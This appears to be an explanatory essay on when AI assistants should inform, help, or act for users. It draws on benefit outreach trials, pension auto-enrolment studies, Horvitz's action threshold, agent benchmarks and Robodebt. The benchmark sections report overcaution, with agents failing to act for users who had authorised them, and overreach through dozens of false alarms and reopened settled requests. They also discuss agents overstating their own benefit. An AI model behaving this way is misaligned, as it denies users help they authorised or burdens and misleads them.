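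However, an agency can automatically pay only the people in its records. Anyone who had not filed a 2021 return still had to file one before a deadline to get the credit. The original stimulus payments had the same problem. Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of Californians on food or cash assistance, who live in some of the state's poorest households, were at risk of missing pandemic payments because they had not filed returns.

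Bhargava and Manoli mention that around 1990 the IRS automatically sent the Earned Income Tax Credit to taxpayers who appeared to qualify but had not claimed it. By the time of their trial, the IRS was instead sending such taxpayers a worksheet to sign. The worksheet covered some facts that a tax return may not settle, such as whether a person's Social Security card was valid for employment.

People who knew they failed one of the conditions had no reason to return the worksheet. The signature was therefore not necessarily a formality, even though nearly everyone who returned the worksheet got paid. For the same reason, the agency could not tell from the replies how many of the people who didn't reply qualified.

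Food benefits are even less suitable for automatic payment. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo explain that nobody can tell from existing government records alone whether a person qualifies for SNAP, because eligibility can depend on details the applicant has to supply, such as rent and medical expenses. The applicant also has to prove her identity and address and be interviewed.

### An assistant cannot do what an agency does

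When the IRS sent out these payments, it made a decision within its own responsibilities, using its own records and public money. An AI assistant can only submit a claim, which is a statement to an agency about the person. If the assistant has the facts wrong, it has made a false statement in that person's name. The success of automatic payments therefore supports having agencies pay automatically, but only weakly supports assistants that apply without asking.

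How an assistant should help with compensation for a late train depends on how the railway pays it. If the railway refunds every ticket on a train that was two hours late, the assistant only has to check that the money arrived. If the railway requires a claim, the passenger may have to declare that she travelled. The assistant can see the ticket in her email, but the ticket doesn't show whether she got on the train. The assistant could fill in the rest of the claim and ask her whether she travelled.

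A supporter of bolder assistants could reply that telling and helping fail the people who most need them. In Pennsylvania, the people who never called were needier than those who did. An assistant that applied for them without waiting for an answer might be the only help they got.

This is a serious argument for automatic payment by agencies, but it works less well for assistants, and not only because of consent. A person who does not answer a message about food benefits will not answer questions about her savings or who shares her meals either, so the assistant would have to guess. The state would then want documents and an interview. The application might well fail, or succeed on false information. A second attempt to reach her, perhaps by phone, would probably achieve more.

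### When each response is enough

Telling someone is usually enough if little work remains and they can manage it alone. A person who has to sign one page needs to know that the page exists, what it is worth and where to send it. An agent should also stop at telling someone if the main question is whether they want the thing at all, because help with the paperwork won't answer that.

Help is worth offering when a task involves several documents, unfamiliar questions or a deadline, as applying for food benefits and filing a first tax return both do. The trials suggest that the help should continue until the application is submitted, and that a link to a help centre is a poor substitute. People should also be able to decline the help easily at every stage. Otherwise an efficient assistant may finish an application for someone who only half wants it, like the people in Pennsylvania who withdrew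 or missed their appointments.

Providing a benefit without an application makes sense when an institution can calculate it from reliable records, nearly everyone wants it and it requires no new declaration. An assistant comes closest to this when it already has permission for a step and all the facts it needs. For example, if a user has told it to use vouchers whenever it can, it might redeem a $10 voucher that a shop has credited to her account. If she has to confirm the facts herself, the assistant should prepare the claim and wait for her to do so.

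### Helping Ruth with the form

Ruth is the right age for the Pennsylvania trial and may be on Medicaid, so its results are a reasonable guide to how she might respond. They suggest that she would be more likely to apply if she got a message followed by help with the application than if she got the message alone. We can't tell from them whether she would accept that help from software as readily as from a patient person on the phone.

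Before writing to her, the assistant should estimate how much she might receive, because the amount affects whether applying is worth her time. In 2016, payments for a person living alone in Pennsylvania typically ranged from $16 to $194 a month. Five hours of paperwork may not be worth $16 a month, although the assistant would reduce the hours. It could write, "You may qualify for help with groceries. I can't tell yet whether it would be a little or a lot. Can I ask you four questions to find out?"

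If she doesn't reply, one reminder a few weeks later is reasonable. In Pennsylvania, a single postcard accounted for about 20% of the calls and applications in the group that got only a letter. A fifth or sixth message is much harder to justify. If she says no, the assistant should drop the subject.

If she says yes, the agent can do most of what the charity's staff did. It can find the amounts of her rent and pension in her bank records, ask whether she has savings elsewhere and who shares her meals, and find the letter that proves her address. It should ask specifically about medical expenses, since they can increase the payment and she may not think to mention them. It should also warn her that the state turned down about a quarter of applications in the trial, so that a refusal does not shock her.

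Ruth still has to attest that the form's statements are true. The assistant can show her each statement with its source, such as "Rent: $640, from your bank payment on 1 March", and mark anything it has inferred. It should not tick the declaration for her, even if it is sure of every figure, because the declaration is about what she knows. Once she has confirmed the statements and told it to send the form, it should submit the application immediately instead of leaving her with a file to upload.

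The state will then want to interview her. She has to answer the questions herself, but the assistant can put the appointment in her calendar, list the documents she will need and remind her that morning.

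## Checking whether an automatic choice leaves people better off

Even thorough outreach leaves the last step to the person. Automatic pension enrolment takes that step for them, and employers have used it long enough for researchers to track people's savings for years afterwards. Early studies mostly counted who joined, but later ones tried to estimate how much extra money people ended up with, and found a good deal less than the early results had suggested.

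### How automatic enrolment works

The usual workplace pension in the United States is a 401(k), an account that an employee pays into from each pay cheque. Many employers match part of what the employee contributes. Under the older opt-in system, new employees saved nothing unless they signed up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer chooses the investment and the contribution rate, usually between 3% and 6% of pay. Some employers add automatic escalation, which raises the contribution rate every year, typically by one percentage point, until it reaches a cap or the employee objects.

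*Automatic enrolment* (Cribb, Karjalainen and O'Brien, 2026) describes the current law on workplace pensions in Britain. Employers must enrol staff who are between 22 and the state pension age and earn at least £10,000 a year. At least 8% of earnings between £6,240 and £50,270 must go into the pension, including at least 3% from the employer. For somebody earning £26,240, the minimum is £1,600 a year, including at least £600 from the employer.

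The best-known early evidence comes from *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), which studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new staff in its retirement savings plan at 3% of pay. Among people who had worked there for 3 to 15 months, participation rose from 37% to 86%, according to *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an overview that Madrian co-wrote. Nearly two-thirds of the people enrolled automatically had not changed their contribution rate or their investments.

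Many of these employees also missed part of their employer's matching money by staying at the default contribution rate, as Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* explains. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes an earlier version of Madrian and Shea's paper, which included simulations where people who kept the default could have less in total after a few years than under opt-in. Total saving can therefore fall even when participation more than doubles.

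### Following the money after people join

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine American firms. Four had introduced automatic enrolment, two had added automatic escalation to an existing scheme, and three had introduced both at once. Each change applied only to people hired from a certain date, so the study compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before, adjusting for age, sex, pay and length of service.

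They wanted a single number for how much each person kept. To get it, they rebuilt every account month by month, assuming that all investments earned 5% a year, so that luck on the stock market would not affect the comparison:

balance this month = 1.05^(1/12) × balance last month + c × (1 + m × v) / 12

Here c is the share of salary the employee contributes, m is the rate at which the employer matches it, and v is the share of the match the employee keeps when leaving the firm. The balance is a multiple of annual salary. The researchers then subtracted the withdrawals that people typically make when they leave, and calculated the steady contribution rate that would have produced the same final sum with no employer money and no withdrawals.

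Suppose a woman pays in 4% of her salary and her employer adds another 4%. Her equivalent rate is 8% if she keeps everything, 4% if she leaves before she is entitled to the employer's money, and 2% if she then spends half of what remains.

The table shows how much the automatic policies raised this rate, in percentage points of income, as the researchers took more into account.

| What the estimate includes | Automatic enrolment | Escalation added to enrolment | Both together |
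|---|---|---|---|
| First year of saving, assuming 85% accept escalation | – | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| First year of saving, with actual acceptance | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Five years of saving | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Employer money lost on leaving | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Withdrawals | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Across the nine firms, the average effect fell from 2.6 points to 0.6.

The 85% figure came from an earlier study that mostly counted people who had opted out before the first increase was due, without checking whether contributions then went up. Choi and colleagues checked this in a wider group of 21 plans and found that only 43% of employees still at their firm took the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Some employees had already chosen a rate at or above the cap, but only 54% of those below it took the first increase. Acceptance is higher, at about 63%, in plans run by Vanguard, a large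 pension provider. Using Vanguard's rates raises the final estimates to 0.9 points for escalation alone and 1.1 for both policies together, still far below those in the first row of the table.

The estimated effect falls again because people catch up on their own. Employees who had to opt in started later but raised their contributions faster, and most of those who accepted automatic increases would probably have raised their rates at a similar pace anyway. People were also less passive than is often assumed. At the firms with automatic enrolment alone, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their rate at least twice since their fourth month.

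Frequent job changes reduce the effect further. Depending on the firm, between 43% and 90% of new staff left within five years. Four of the nine firms let people keep the employer's contributions only after three years' service, which meant many leavers lost that money.

In most cases, withdrawals cause the largest fall. On average, people cashed out 42% of their balance when they left their jobs. At the time, an employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 without the employee's consent and post a cheque. More than 90% of the money in accounts that small left the pension system. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so some people may have both joined and left a pension by default, without making a decision either time.

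An extra 0.6% of income is still worth having. At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, the gain equalled 19% of what earlier recruits had saved. But nine firms is a small sample, and the method assumes that people who leave behave the same way at their next employer, under the same rules. Some withdrawals also aren't losses, because somebody between jobs may need the money for rent more than they will need it at 70. The study measures how much wealth the default added, which is a better test than participation but doesn't fully measure whether people's lives went better.

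### A default that suited almost nobody

Those plans had fairly modest defaults. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied a British company with a default of 12% of pay and an odd matching rule. The company added nothing to the first 12% that an employee contributed, then matched the next 6% pound for pound. Someone who contributed 12% for two years got nothing from the employer. Contributing 6% one year and 18% the next would have taken about the same amount from their pay and earned them 6% of a year's salary from the employer.

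After 12 months, only 25% of employees had never opted out of this default, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. About 31% had moved to 4%, the lowest rate the plan normally allowed. It seems that employees will not stay at just any rate an employer sets.

But the people who did stay were disproportionately low-paid. Employees who chose higher contribution rates generally earned more, but those at 12% earned about a third less than that pattern predicts. The evidence suggests that 12% didn't suit low earners better. When lower-paid employees left the default, they moved an average of 6.9 percentage points away from it, compared with 6.0 for higher-paid employees. Beshears and colleagues conclude that procrastination or a lack of financial knowledge probably explains part of why low earners were more likely to stay.

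The study covers 671 employees at one company and has no comparison group, so it cannot show what these people would have done under opt-in. There is also a case for the 12% default, since it prompted most people to choose for themselves, and those who kept it were saving more than most of their colleagues. But the people who found it hardest to choose were the most likely to keep a rate that earned them no employer money.

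### Where the extra savings came from

A pension balance can grow because its owner spends less or because they borrow more. Britain's introduction of automatic enrolment gave researchers a good way to tell which was happening. For employers with 2 to 29 staff, the regulator set starting dates between June 2015 and April 2017 using the last two digits of their payroll tax numbers, which made the dates effectively random. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024) linked the pension records of about 650,000 employees to their credit files in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* and compared employees whose employers had started earlier with those whose employers had started later.

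Each extra month of pension enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average person's pension savings and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as personal loans and overdrafts. New borrowing therefore offset about a fifth of the new pension saving. Much of that saving came from employers and tax relief, so the new borrowing was about half as large as the employees' own contributions.

Other results were more encouraging. After 41 months, the share of people with a loan default in the previous six years was 1.6 percentage points lower. People were also slightly more likely to have a mortgage, which adds to their debt but pays for a home.

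Beshears and colleagues could not establish why borrowing rose. Some people may have borrowed sensibly, because opting out would have cost them an employer contribution of £16 to £19 a month. Others may have kept spending as before because they hadn't noticed that their pay had shrunk. The results exclude the 14% who opted out. An earlier study of civilian employees of the US Army found no clear increase in debt, but its sample was too small to rule out an increase of this size.

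### High participation and too little saving

The British policy has been a great success, judged by participation. Cribb and colleagues report that the share of eligible private sector employees saving in a workplace pension rose from just over 40% in 2012 to 89% in 2024. Across all eligible employees, participation reached 90% in 2025, or 22.6 million people, according to Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher* (2026). At private employers with fewer than five staff, participation was only about 55%.

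Around 11–12% of people who had newly started saving into a workplace pension opted out, according to figures from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends* (2026) notes that opting out and stopping saving both rose in the latest year but remain low.

In May 2026 a government-appointed commission estimated that 15 million people in Britain were saving too little for retirement (*Britain is undersaving for retirement warns Pensions Commission*). People can belong to a pension and still save too little, because they may pay very little into it. The number of people saving too little also depends on what counts as enough. Cribb and colleagues studied private sector employees aged 25 to 59 who are building up a pension pot of their own. They project that 66% of them will avoid a large fall in living standards when they retire, and that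 91% will reach a basic minimum standard.

### Who loses when everyone gets the same default

The obvious remedy, raising the minimum contribution, would take the most from people who can least spare it. Cribb and colleagues modelled an increase from 8% to 12%. If employers eventually recovered their share through lower wages, take-home pay for the lowest-paid third of employees would fall by 1.2% if contributions still started at £6,240 of earnings, and by 4.0% if they started from the first pound. In its response to the commission, the British actuaries' professional body (IFoA, 2026) supports higher minimums that target particular earnings bands, so that low earners do not save more at the expense of an adequate standard of living. It also wants contributions from the first pound, which is hard to reconcile with that aim unless low earners pay a lower rate.

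Some people save less because of the default. One of the nine American firms had a default of 5%, and its recruits had been keen savers even before automatic enrolment. Automatic enrolment initially raised new recruits' total contributions 2.3 percentage points of income above those of earlier recruits, but by the twelfth month the difference was only 0.6 points, although participation was still higher. Choi and colleagues infer that the default was holding down the contributions of people who would otherwise have chosen a high rate.

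Employees who soon change jobs can also do badly. Someone who earns $30,000 and contributes 3% has about $1,800 of her own in the account after two years. If she leaves then, a year before she is entitled to her employer's contributions, and withdraws her money, she will owe income tax and usually a 10% penalty of roughly $180. Unless her investments did well, she might have been better off with an ordinary savings account.

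### What it means when someone stays

A person may stay in a default because they agree with it, have not noticed it or keep putting off a change. Madrian and Shea add that some employees take the default as advice from their employer.

In their overview, Beshears, Choi and colleagues describe a 2001 survey of employees at a large American firm. 68% thought they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more in the near future, but only 3% did. Most of those who planned to save more therefore kept their existing savings rate even though they weren't content with it.

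Changing the default tests more directly whether people stay at a rate because they prefer it. One employer first enrolled new staff at 3% of pay and later at 6%. After 15 to 24 months, 28% of the people who started under the 3% default were contributing 3%, compared with 4% of those who started under the 6% default. If the 28% had stayed at 3% because they thought it was right, a similar share of the later recruits should have moved down to it. Apparently about six out of seven of them would have contributed at a different rate if the default had been 6%.

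Even people who pay attention may keep part of a default. In the 12% plan, 66% of employees still had the default investments after a year, but nearly three-quarters of that group had changed their contribution rate, so those employees had clearly looked at their pensions. They may have trusted the employer to know more about investments, or found the default good enough. Keeping the default for either reason is closer to agreement than keeping it through inattention, though it still falls short of choosing those particular funds.

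When a user doesn't cancel an automatic choice, that can be weak evidence that they want it. In a hypothetical example, an agent starts moving spare cash into savings for 1,000 users, of whom 600 want this and 400 do not. Six of the 600 cancel by mistake, and only 100 of the 400 notice and cancel. The company sees 89% acceptance, but only 66% of the users who did not cancel want the transfers, compared with 60% of all users. Cancelling is far more informative, because 94% of those who cancel do not want the transfers.

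Silence would be better evidence if nearly everyone who disliked the transfers noticed and cancelled them. A company can test this by asking a random sample of silent users whether they know about the transfers and want them to continue.

### Making people choose

Another way to avoid relying on silence is active choice, in which the employer sets no default and requires each employee to name a contribution rate by a deadline. Carroll and colleagues studied this in 2009 at a large employer that had switched from active choice to opt-in. According to Beshears, Choi and colleagues, participation in the third month had been 28 percentage points higher under active choice, a level that took two and a half years to reach under opt-in. Many employees evidently wanted to join and were putting it off.

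Active choice works best where people's needs differ widely, because no single default would suit most of them. They also need to know enough to choose well. Most employees probably have some idea of how much they can afford to save, but far fewer can say how to divide their savings among the eleven investment funds the 12% plan offered. The choice must also matter enough to justify the interruption.

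Asking people a simpler question can achieve some of the benefit. Two large employers sent a form to employees who had not joined the savings plan. The contribution rate and investment were already filled in, so employees only had to tick a box to join. Participation among these employees rose by 10 to 20 percentage points within three months. Later work found the form equally effective with a rate of 2%, 3% or 4%. Ticking the box was a real decision to join, but it is probably weak evidence that people preferred the rate, because they seem to have accepted whichever number they saw.

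Whether to save each month, and roughly how much, is a good candidate for active choice. Users differ, and they know about expenses the agent has not seen, such as a roof repair or a wedding. Choosing among eleven funds is a poor candidate unless the user has asked to choose.

### What to measure after an agent acts

The pension research suggests that a company should judge an automatic action by what people end up with. If an agent moves spare cash into savings, the company should measure how much users own and owe a year or two later, compared with similar users for whom the agent made no transfers. This is a better measure than the share of transfers that users let through, which is the easiest figure to collect.

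An agent that counts only the money it saves can greatly overstate how much it has helped. Suppose it moves $100 a month into an account that pays 4% a year. The user doesn't cut spending by the full $100, and each month puts another $60 on a credit card that charges 24%. After a year, the savings account holds about $1,220, but the extra card debt has reached about $805. The user is better off by roughly $415, but the agent would report nearly three times that amount.

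Similar side effects occur with credit cards. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Medina in which reminders to pay credit card bills led to more overdraft fees on current accounts, presumably because people paid the card with money they needed for something else. They also cite an experiment that made the option to automatically pay only the minimum on a credit card harder to find. People set up larger automatic payments, but Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues add that they made fewer payments by hand, so their debt did not fall. An agent that counted late fees avoided or automatic payments set up would have recorded both cases as successes.

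Detecting such effects requires a comparison group and broad enough data. A company could copy the British regulator by turning the feature on in random order for users who have agreed to have it, then comparing those who start early with those who start later. It should keep counting people who stop using the agent, since Choi and colleagues found that much of the benefit disappeared when people left. The agent may not have access to records of a loan at another bank, just as pension records alone could not have revealed the extra debt in Britain, so the company could ask a sample of users to share their full finances for the study. This would be less intrusive than collecting everyone's.

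### Whether a personal default would do better

If a single default harms some people, giving each person their own seems natural. Choi and colleagues suggest a modest version, in which the default contribution rate depends on a trait such as age, or follows the employee from one job to the next instead of resetting to a low rate. They did not test either idea. An agent could tailor defaults more closely, because it can see more about each person than an employer does.

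An agent needs the right information to judge whether an automatic choice leaves someone better off. Suppose a new employee owes $3,000 on a credit card that charges 24% interest, and her employer matches her pension contributions up to 4% of her salary. If the employer's money is hers immediately, she should probably contribute 4% and put anything left over towards the card. If she must stay three years to keep it but expects to leave after one, she should probably pay off the card first. Her salary and age are the same in both cases, so the agent also has to know the interest rate on her debt, the employer's rules and her plans. It may be able to learn her plans only by asking her.

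A personalized default also needs testing against a uniform one, using the same final outcomes. An agent that tailors the rate to an incomplete bank record could do worse than a flat 5%. The mistake would also be harder to notice, because each user would have a different rate and no way to look up what it should have been.

The agent should be especially careful about inferring preferences from settings people have left unchanged. In the 12% plan, an agent that treated staying at the default as a preference would have concluded that low earners especially liked a rate that brought them no employer contribution, and it might have recommended that rate to the next low earner who joined.

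## Weighing the cost of mistakes

An agent has to decide whether to act before it knows how the action will turn out. It can do something the person does not want, or fail to do something they would have liked. How sure it needs to be before acting depends on how bad each mistake would be.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out a rule for when an assistant should act, using LookOut as his example. LookOut was an experimental assistant for Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar program. Whenever a user opened an email, it estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule a meeting, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled in the details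 for the user to check. If it asked and the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### The action threshold

Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes, since the user either wants the action or does not, and the agent either acts or does not. A simpler version needs only three quantities:

- p is the probability that the person wants the action.
- B is the benefit, meaning how much better off the person is if the agent does something they want than if it does nothing.
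- C is the cost of acting wrongly, meaning how much worse off the person is if the agent does something they do not want than if it does nothing.

Compared with doing nothing, acting is worth on average

pB − (1 − p)C

which is above zero when

p > C / (B + C)

This is the action threshold when the only alternative is to do nothing. Suppose an agent finds an internet provider that would save its user $100 a year, so B is 100. If he doesn't want to switch, perhaps because his work depends on his current line, undoing the change would cost him $400 in fees and lost time. The threshold is 400/500, or 80%. An agent that switched him when it was only 70% sure he wanted to would leave him $50 worse off on average.

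How sure an agent must be before acting depends only on the ratio of C to B. If a ready-made appointment is worth 10 and an unwanted calendar window, a small nuisance, is worth −5, LookOut needs to be only 33% sure. The ratio can also be worked out from the threshold. LookOut let users set the thresholds themselves, and a user who tells an agent to act only if it is 95% sure implies that a wrong action is 19 times as bad as a right one is good.

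The threshold for acting depends on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is deep in another task, so the agent should be surer before it acts. The threshold is lower when someone is in a hurry, because they lose more if help doesn't come. An agent can also make its mistakes less harmful by doing less when it is less sure. For example, when LookOut couldn't tell which day an email meant, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and let the user pick the day.

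### Asking first

A question has a cost too, because the person has to stop, read and answer. Call this cost a, and suppose that everyone replies and knows what they want. The agent then acts only for people who say yes, so asking is worth pB − a. Acting straight away is worth pB − (1 − p)C. Acting is therefore better only if (1 − p)C is less than a, or

p > 1 − a/C

If answering takes $5 worth of the internet customer's time, the agent must be 98.75% sure before it switches him without asking. Asking is better than doing nothing whenever pB is greater than a, which here means p is above 5%, so the agent should ask when p is between 5% and 98.75%.

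Many people don't reply, however. Only about 30% of the people who received a letter about food benefits in Pennsylvania called the number on it. Suppose that a share r of people reply, whether or not they want the action, and that the agent does nothing for the rest, as LookOut did. Asking is now worth rpB − a, so acting is better if

pB − (1 − p)C > rpB − a

which rearranges to

p > (C − a) / (C + B(1 − r))

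If only a fifth of people reply, the threshold is 395/480, or 82.3%.

| Share who reply | Asking beats doing nothing above | Acting beats asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 98.75% |
| 50% | 10% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 25% | 82.3% |
| 6.25% | 80% | 80% |

If fewer than 6.25% of people reply, asking is never the best option, so the agent again chooses only between acting and doing nothing, with a threshold of 80% for acting.

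The formula allows an agent to act on weaker evidence when it gets few replies, even if it gets few because it asks badly, with long messages at inconvenient times. Suppose there is an 85% chance that the person wants an action. Acting is worth $25 on average, while asking is worth $12 if 20% reply. But if a shorter question sent at lunchtime raised the reply rate to 50%, asking would be worth $37.50. An agent with a low reply rate should therefore try to improve its questions before it stops asking.

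### What a missing reply can reveal

The formula assumes that people who want the action are as likely to reply as people who don't. When this is false, as it often is, silence is evidence about what the person wants.

Suppose an agent sends the same question to 1,000 people, of whom 850 want the action. If 40% of those who want it reply, but only 10% of the others reply, the silent group contains 510 people who want the action and 135 who don't. The probability that a silent person wants it falls from 85% to 79%, just below the threshold for acting. If the rates are reversed, because people reply mainly to object, the probability rises to 89%.

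The wording of the question probably affects which of these happens. People who want the switch have a reason to answer "Reply yes and I'll switch you", while people who object have a reason to answer "I'll switch you tomorrow unless you say no". This is an argument for "act unless stopped" over "act and report". If 40% of the people who object stop the agent in time, and nobody stops it by mistake, announcing the switch before making it is worth $44 on average, compared with $25 for switching people without notice.

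The calculation leaves out the cost of acting without permission, since even an 89% chance that someone wants a result is not consent. B and C depend only on whether the person wanted the result, but people can want a result and still mind that nobody asked them. In a study by Oh and colleagues, participants lost trust in an agent that skipped their approval even though it did the task correctly. Let d be the cost of not being asked, which applies to every action taken without permission. If everyone replies, acting is now better than asking only if (1 − p)C + d is less than a. For someone who would pay $10 not to be bypassed and $5 not to be interrupted, asking is then better even if the agent is 100% sure they want the result. If only 20% reply, including d raises the threshold for acting from 82.3% to 84.4%. A standing permission removes d, which is one reason the same action can be right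 for one user and wrong for another whose wishes are equally predictable.

### Harm that nobody can undo

C is an average, and averages can hide rare disasters. Suppose that 99 out of 100 unwanted internet switches cost $10 to fix, but one leaves a small business offline in its busiest week, at a cost of $39,010. The average is still $400. A designer who looked at 50 past mistakes would have about a 60% chance of seeing no disaster. In that case, the designer would estimate C at $10, and the threshold would fall from 80% to 9%.

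Some harms can't sensibly be given a number. If the phone line also carries an elderly user's emergency alarm, an unwanted switch might kill her. Setting C very high gives a threshold such as 99.99%, but an agent that has made a few hundred similar decisions can't know whether it is right 99% or 99.99% of the time. A fixed rule that the agent must ask before changing such a line is safer than a calculation.

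An irreversible act also removes the chance to learn more. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its user wants to delete 4,000 blurred photographs and stop paying for extra storage, with the same B and C as before. Deleting them tonight is worth $50 on average. But the user is back from a walking holiday on Monday and will certainly answer then. If the delay and the question together cost $5, waiting is worth $85 on average, so the agent does better to wait even though 90% is well above the threshold at which deleting beats doing nothing. If the storage company keeps deleted files for 30 days and the user notices a mistake within that period, it might cost him only $20 worth of time, and the threshold would fall to 17%.

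Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. If a refund window closes at midnight and the user is asleep, they probably won't answer a question in time, so r is close to zero. The agent then has to choose between acting and letting the refund go.

### The same mistake across many users

The threshold balances one person's gains against the same person's losses. If an agent makes 100 decisions for the internet customer and is right about 85 of them, he gains $8,500 and loses $6,000, which leaves him $2,500 ahead. If it instead makes one decision for each of a million people with the same accuracy, the net gain is $25 million, but 150,000 people lose $400 each and are not compensated by the 850,000 who gain.

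The losses may also fall repeatedly on the same people. An agent that assumes everybody has a steady income will keep making mistakes about people who do seasonal or casual work. It could be right 85% of the time overall but only 40% of the time for them. A company that checks only the overall figure would conclude that the agent is above the threshold, so it should calculate accuracy separately for groups whose circumstances differ.

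Mistakes at this scale may not be independent. "A 15% chance of being wrong" could mean that about 150,000 of a million users will be unhappy with the action. It could also mean a 15% chance that the agent has misread a rule that applies to everyone, in which case the action is wrong for all million users. For a given C, the expected loss per person is the same in both cases. But a million simultaneous mistakes would overwhelm the helpline, so each would take longer to fix and C would rise. Starting with a few hundred users would reveal a misread rule while affecting few people, but it would do much less to prevent the ordinary disagreements.

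### Whether agents judge well enough

How well the rule works depends on the estimates that go into it. In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of research on always-on assistants, An finds that recent work on AI agents addresses the cost of interrupting people only piecemeal, although researchers studied it rigorously between 1999 and 2017. Recent benchmarks do give some idea of how well agents estimate p.

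Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, for *ProAgentBench*. They then gave AI models the five minutes of activity before a given moment and asked whether the person was about to need help. They counted a person as needing help if the person turned to an AI assistant at that moment. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time, and the person needed help in 60.8% of the cases where it would have offered it. Most models offered help far too readily. GPT-4o-mini caught 96% of the moments when people needed help, but only 53% of its offers were right, which is barely better than offering help every time.

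With the values used above, an agent that acted without asking whenever DeepSeek-V3.2 detected a need would lose $96 per action on average. An agent that only asked would be well above the 5% threshold if everyone replied. A model can therefore be good enough to suggest help but not nearly good enough to act without asking.

In ordinary use, the share of DeepSeek-V3.2's offers that are right could be lower than 60.8%. The results imply that people needed help at about half of the moments in the test, but AI use made up only a quarter of all the recorded activity. If the model made errors at the same rate in ordinary use, only about 34% of its offers would be right. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers chose difficult moments for the test. The models are also old by now, and training can improve them. Training on 741 examples of real behaviour raised a small Llama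 model's accuracy from 57% to 74%, while the same number of invented examples raised it only to 62%.

Newer models do much better on a different task. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months at a company and had an agent search employees' mail, chats, calendars and files for work they still owed. It tested 17 models on the same 120 tasks. Of the tasks an agent raised, the share that were real ranged from 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eleven models were above 82.3%, the threshold if a fifth of people reply, but none reached 98.75%, the threshold if everyone does.

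These tasks were easier to judge than Ruth's wishes because someone at the company had usually put a request in writing. Even so, 60% of the false alarms reopened a request that someone had already answered, and 28% involved requests to a colleague. An assistant that reopens settled matters at work could easily revisit a benefit its user turned down last year.

An agent can also recognise what a person wants but do it badly. When the agents carried out tasks they had correctly identified, they earned full marks about half the time. In 15% of cases the content was wrong or incomplete, and in 10% they used the wrong record, audience or channel. For an agent that acts alone, p should therefore be the probability that the person wants the action and the agent does it properly. If there is a 90% chance that the person wants it and an 85% chance that the agent does it properly, p is about 77%,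 assuming the two are independent.

The way a benchmark scores mistakes can make a reckless agent look good. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 had similar overall scores, 0.65 and 0.64, but GPT-5.6 Sol raised about 7 false alarms per run and Grok 4.7 raised 74. The overall score did not penalise unnecessary work, which amounts to setting C at zero, but it did penalise stopping to ask. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% of the real tasks but stopped to ask, or reported that it was stuck, in 41% of those it attempted, and it finished seventh. Many of its questions were unnecessary because the simulated users had authorised every change in advance, but some would have been sensible with a real user who had authorised nothing.

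### Choosing how far to go

An agent also has to choose the right level of action. Oh and colleagues tested this in Proactivity-Gym, a simulation of ten situations, each lasting 7 to 10 days. Each one, including the £150 monitor purchase, has three invented users who delegate different amounts of work. The agent could learn each user's preferences from what the user had said and from earlier approvals and refusals.

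The researchers tested 23 combinations of nine models and their harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and memory), with up to three harnesses per model. Claude Opus 5 did best, choosing the level users preferred 52.4% of the time, averaged over two harnesses. The other models scored between 39% and 51%. The quality of an agent's work correlated only weakly (0.34) with how often it chose the level users preferred. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason for longer improved its work noticeably but raised its agreement with users only from 51% to 54%.

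Many of the mistakes came from too much caution. When the user wanted the agent to go ahead, it made no valid attempt in 77% of cases. For Claude Opus 5 the figure was 46%. These users had already given permission, so d was zero and the agent's failure to act only lost them B. Raising every threshold would therefore make some agents worse. Each task counted only one answer as correct, though a real user might have accepted two. The results are still a good reason not to let an agent work out its own authority from context.

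The rule depends on accurate probabilities, but these benchmarks score only what the agent chose to do. If an agent estimates a 90% chance that the user wants each of 200 proposed actions, users should want about 180 of them. A company can check this by having the agent record its estimate and then ask before acting, until there are enough answers to compare with the estimates. It should check high probabilities especially carefully, because the agent would act on those without asking.

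### Robodebt

Two governments have shown the risk of acting on a poor inference about hundreds or thousands of people at a time. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to find people who had received too much in benefits because they had not reported all their earnings.

A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The welfare agency divided the yearly total evenly between the fortnights. Suppose a student received benefits for the first half of the year, when she earned nothing, and then worked full-time for the second half at A$2,000 a fortnight. She earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. Averaging made it look as if she had concealed A$1,000 of earnings every fortnight while on benefits, even though she had reported everything correctly.

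Before Robodebt, staff would often have obtained payslips from her employer. Under the scheme, she had to explain the discrepancy herself, sometimes years later and when the employer no longer existed. If she did not reply, the agency could use the average and demand the money. The agency treated silence as confirmation of the debt, even though a person who had moved house or lost her payslips would not have replied either.

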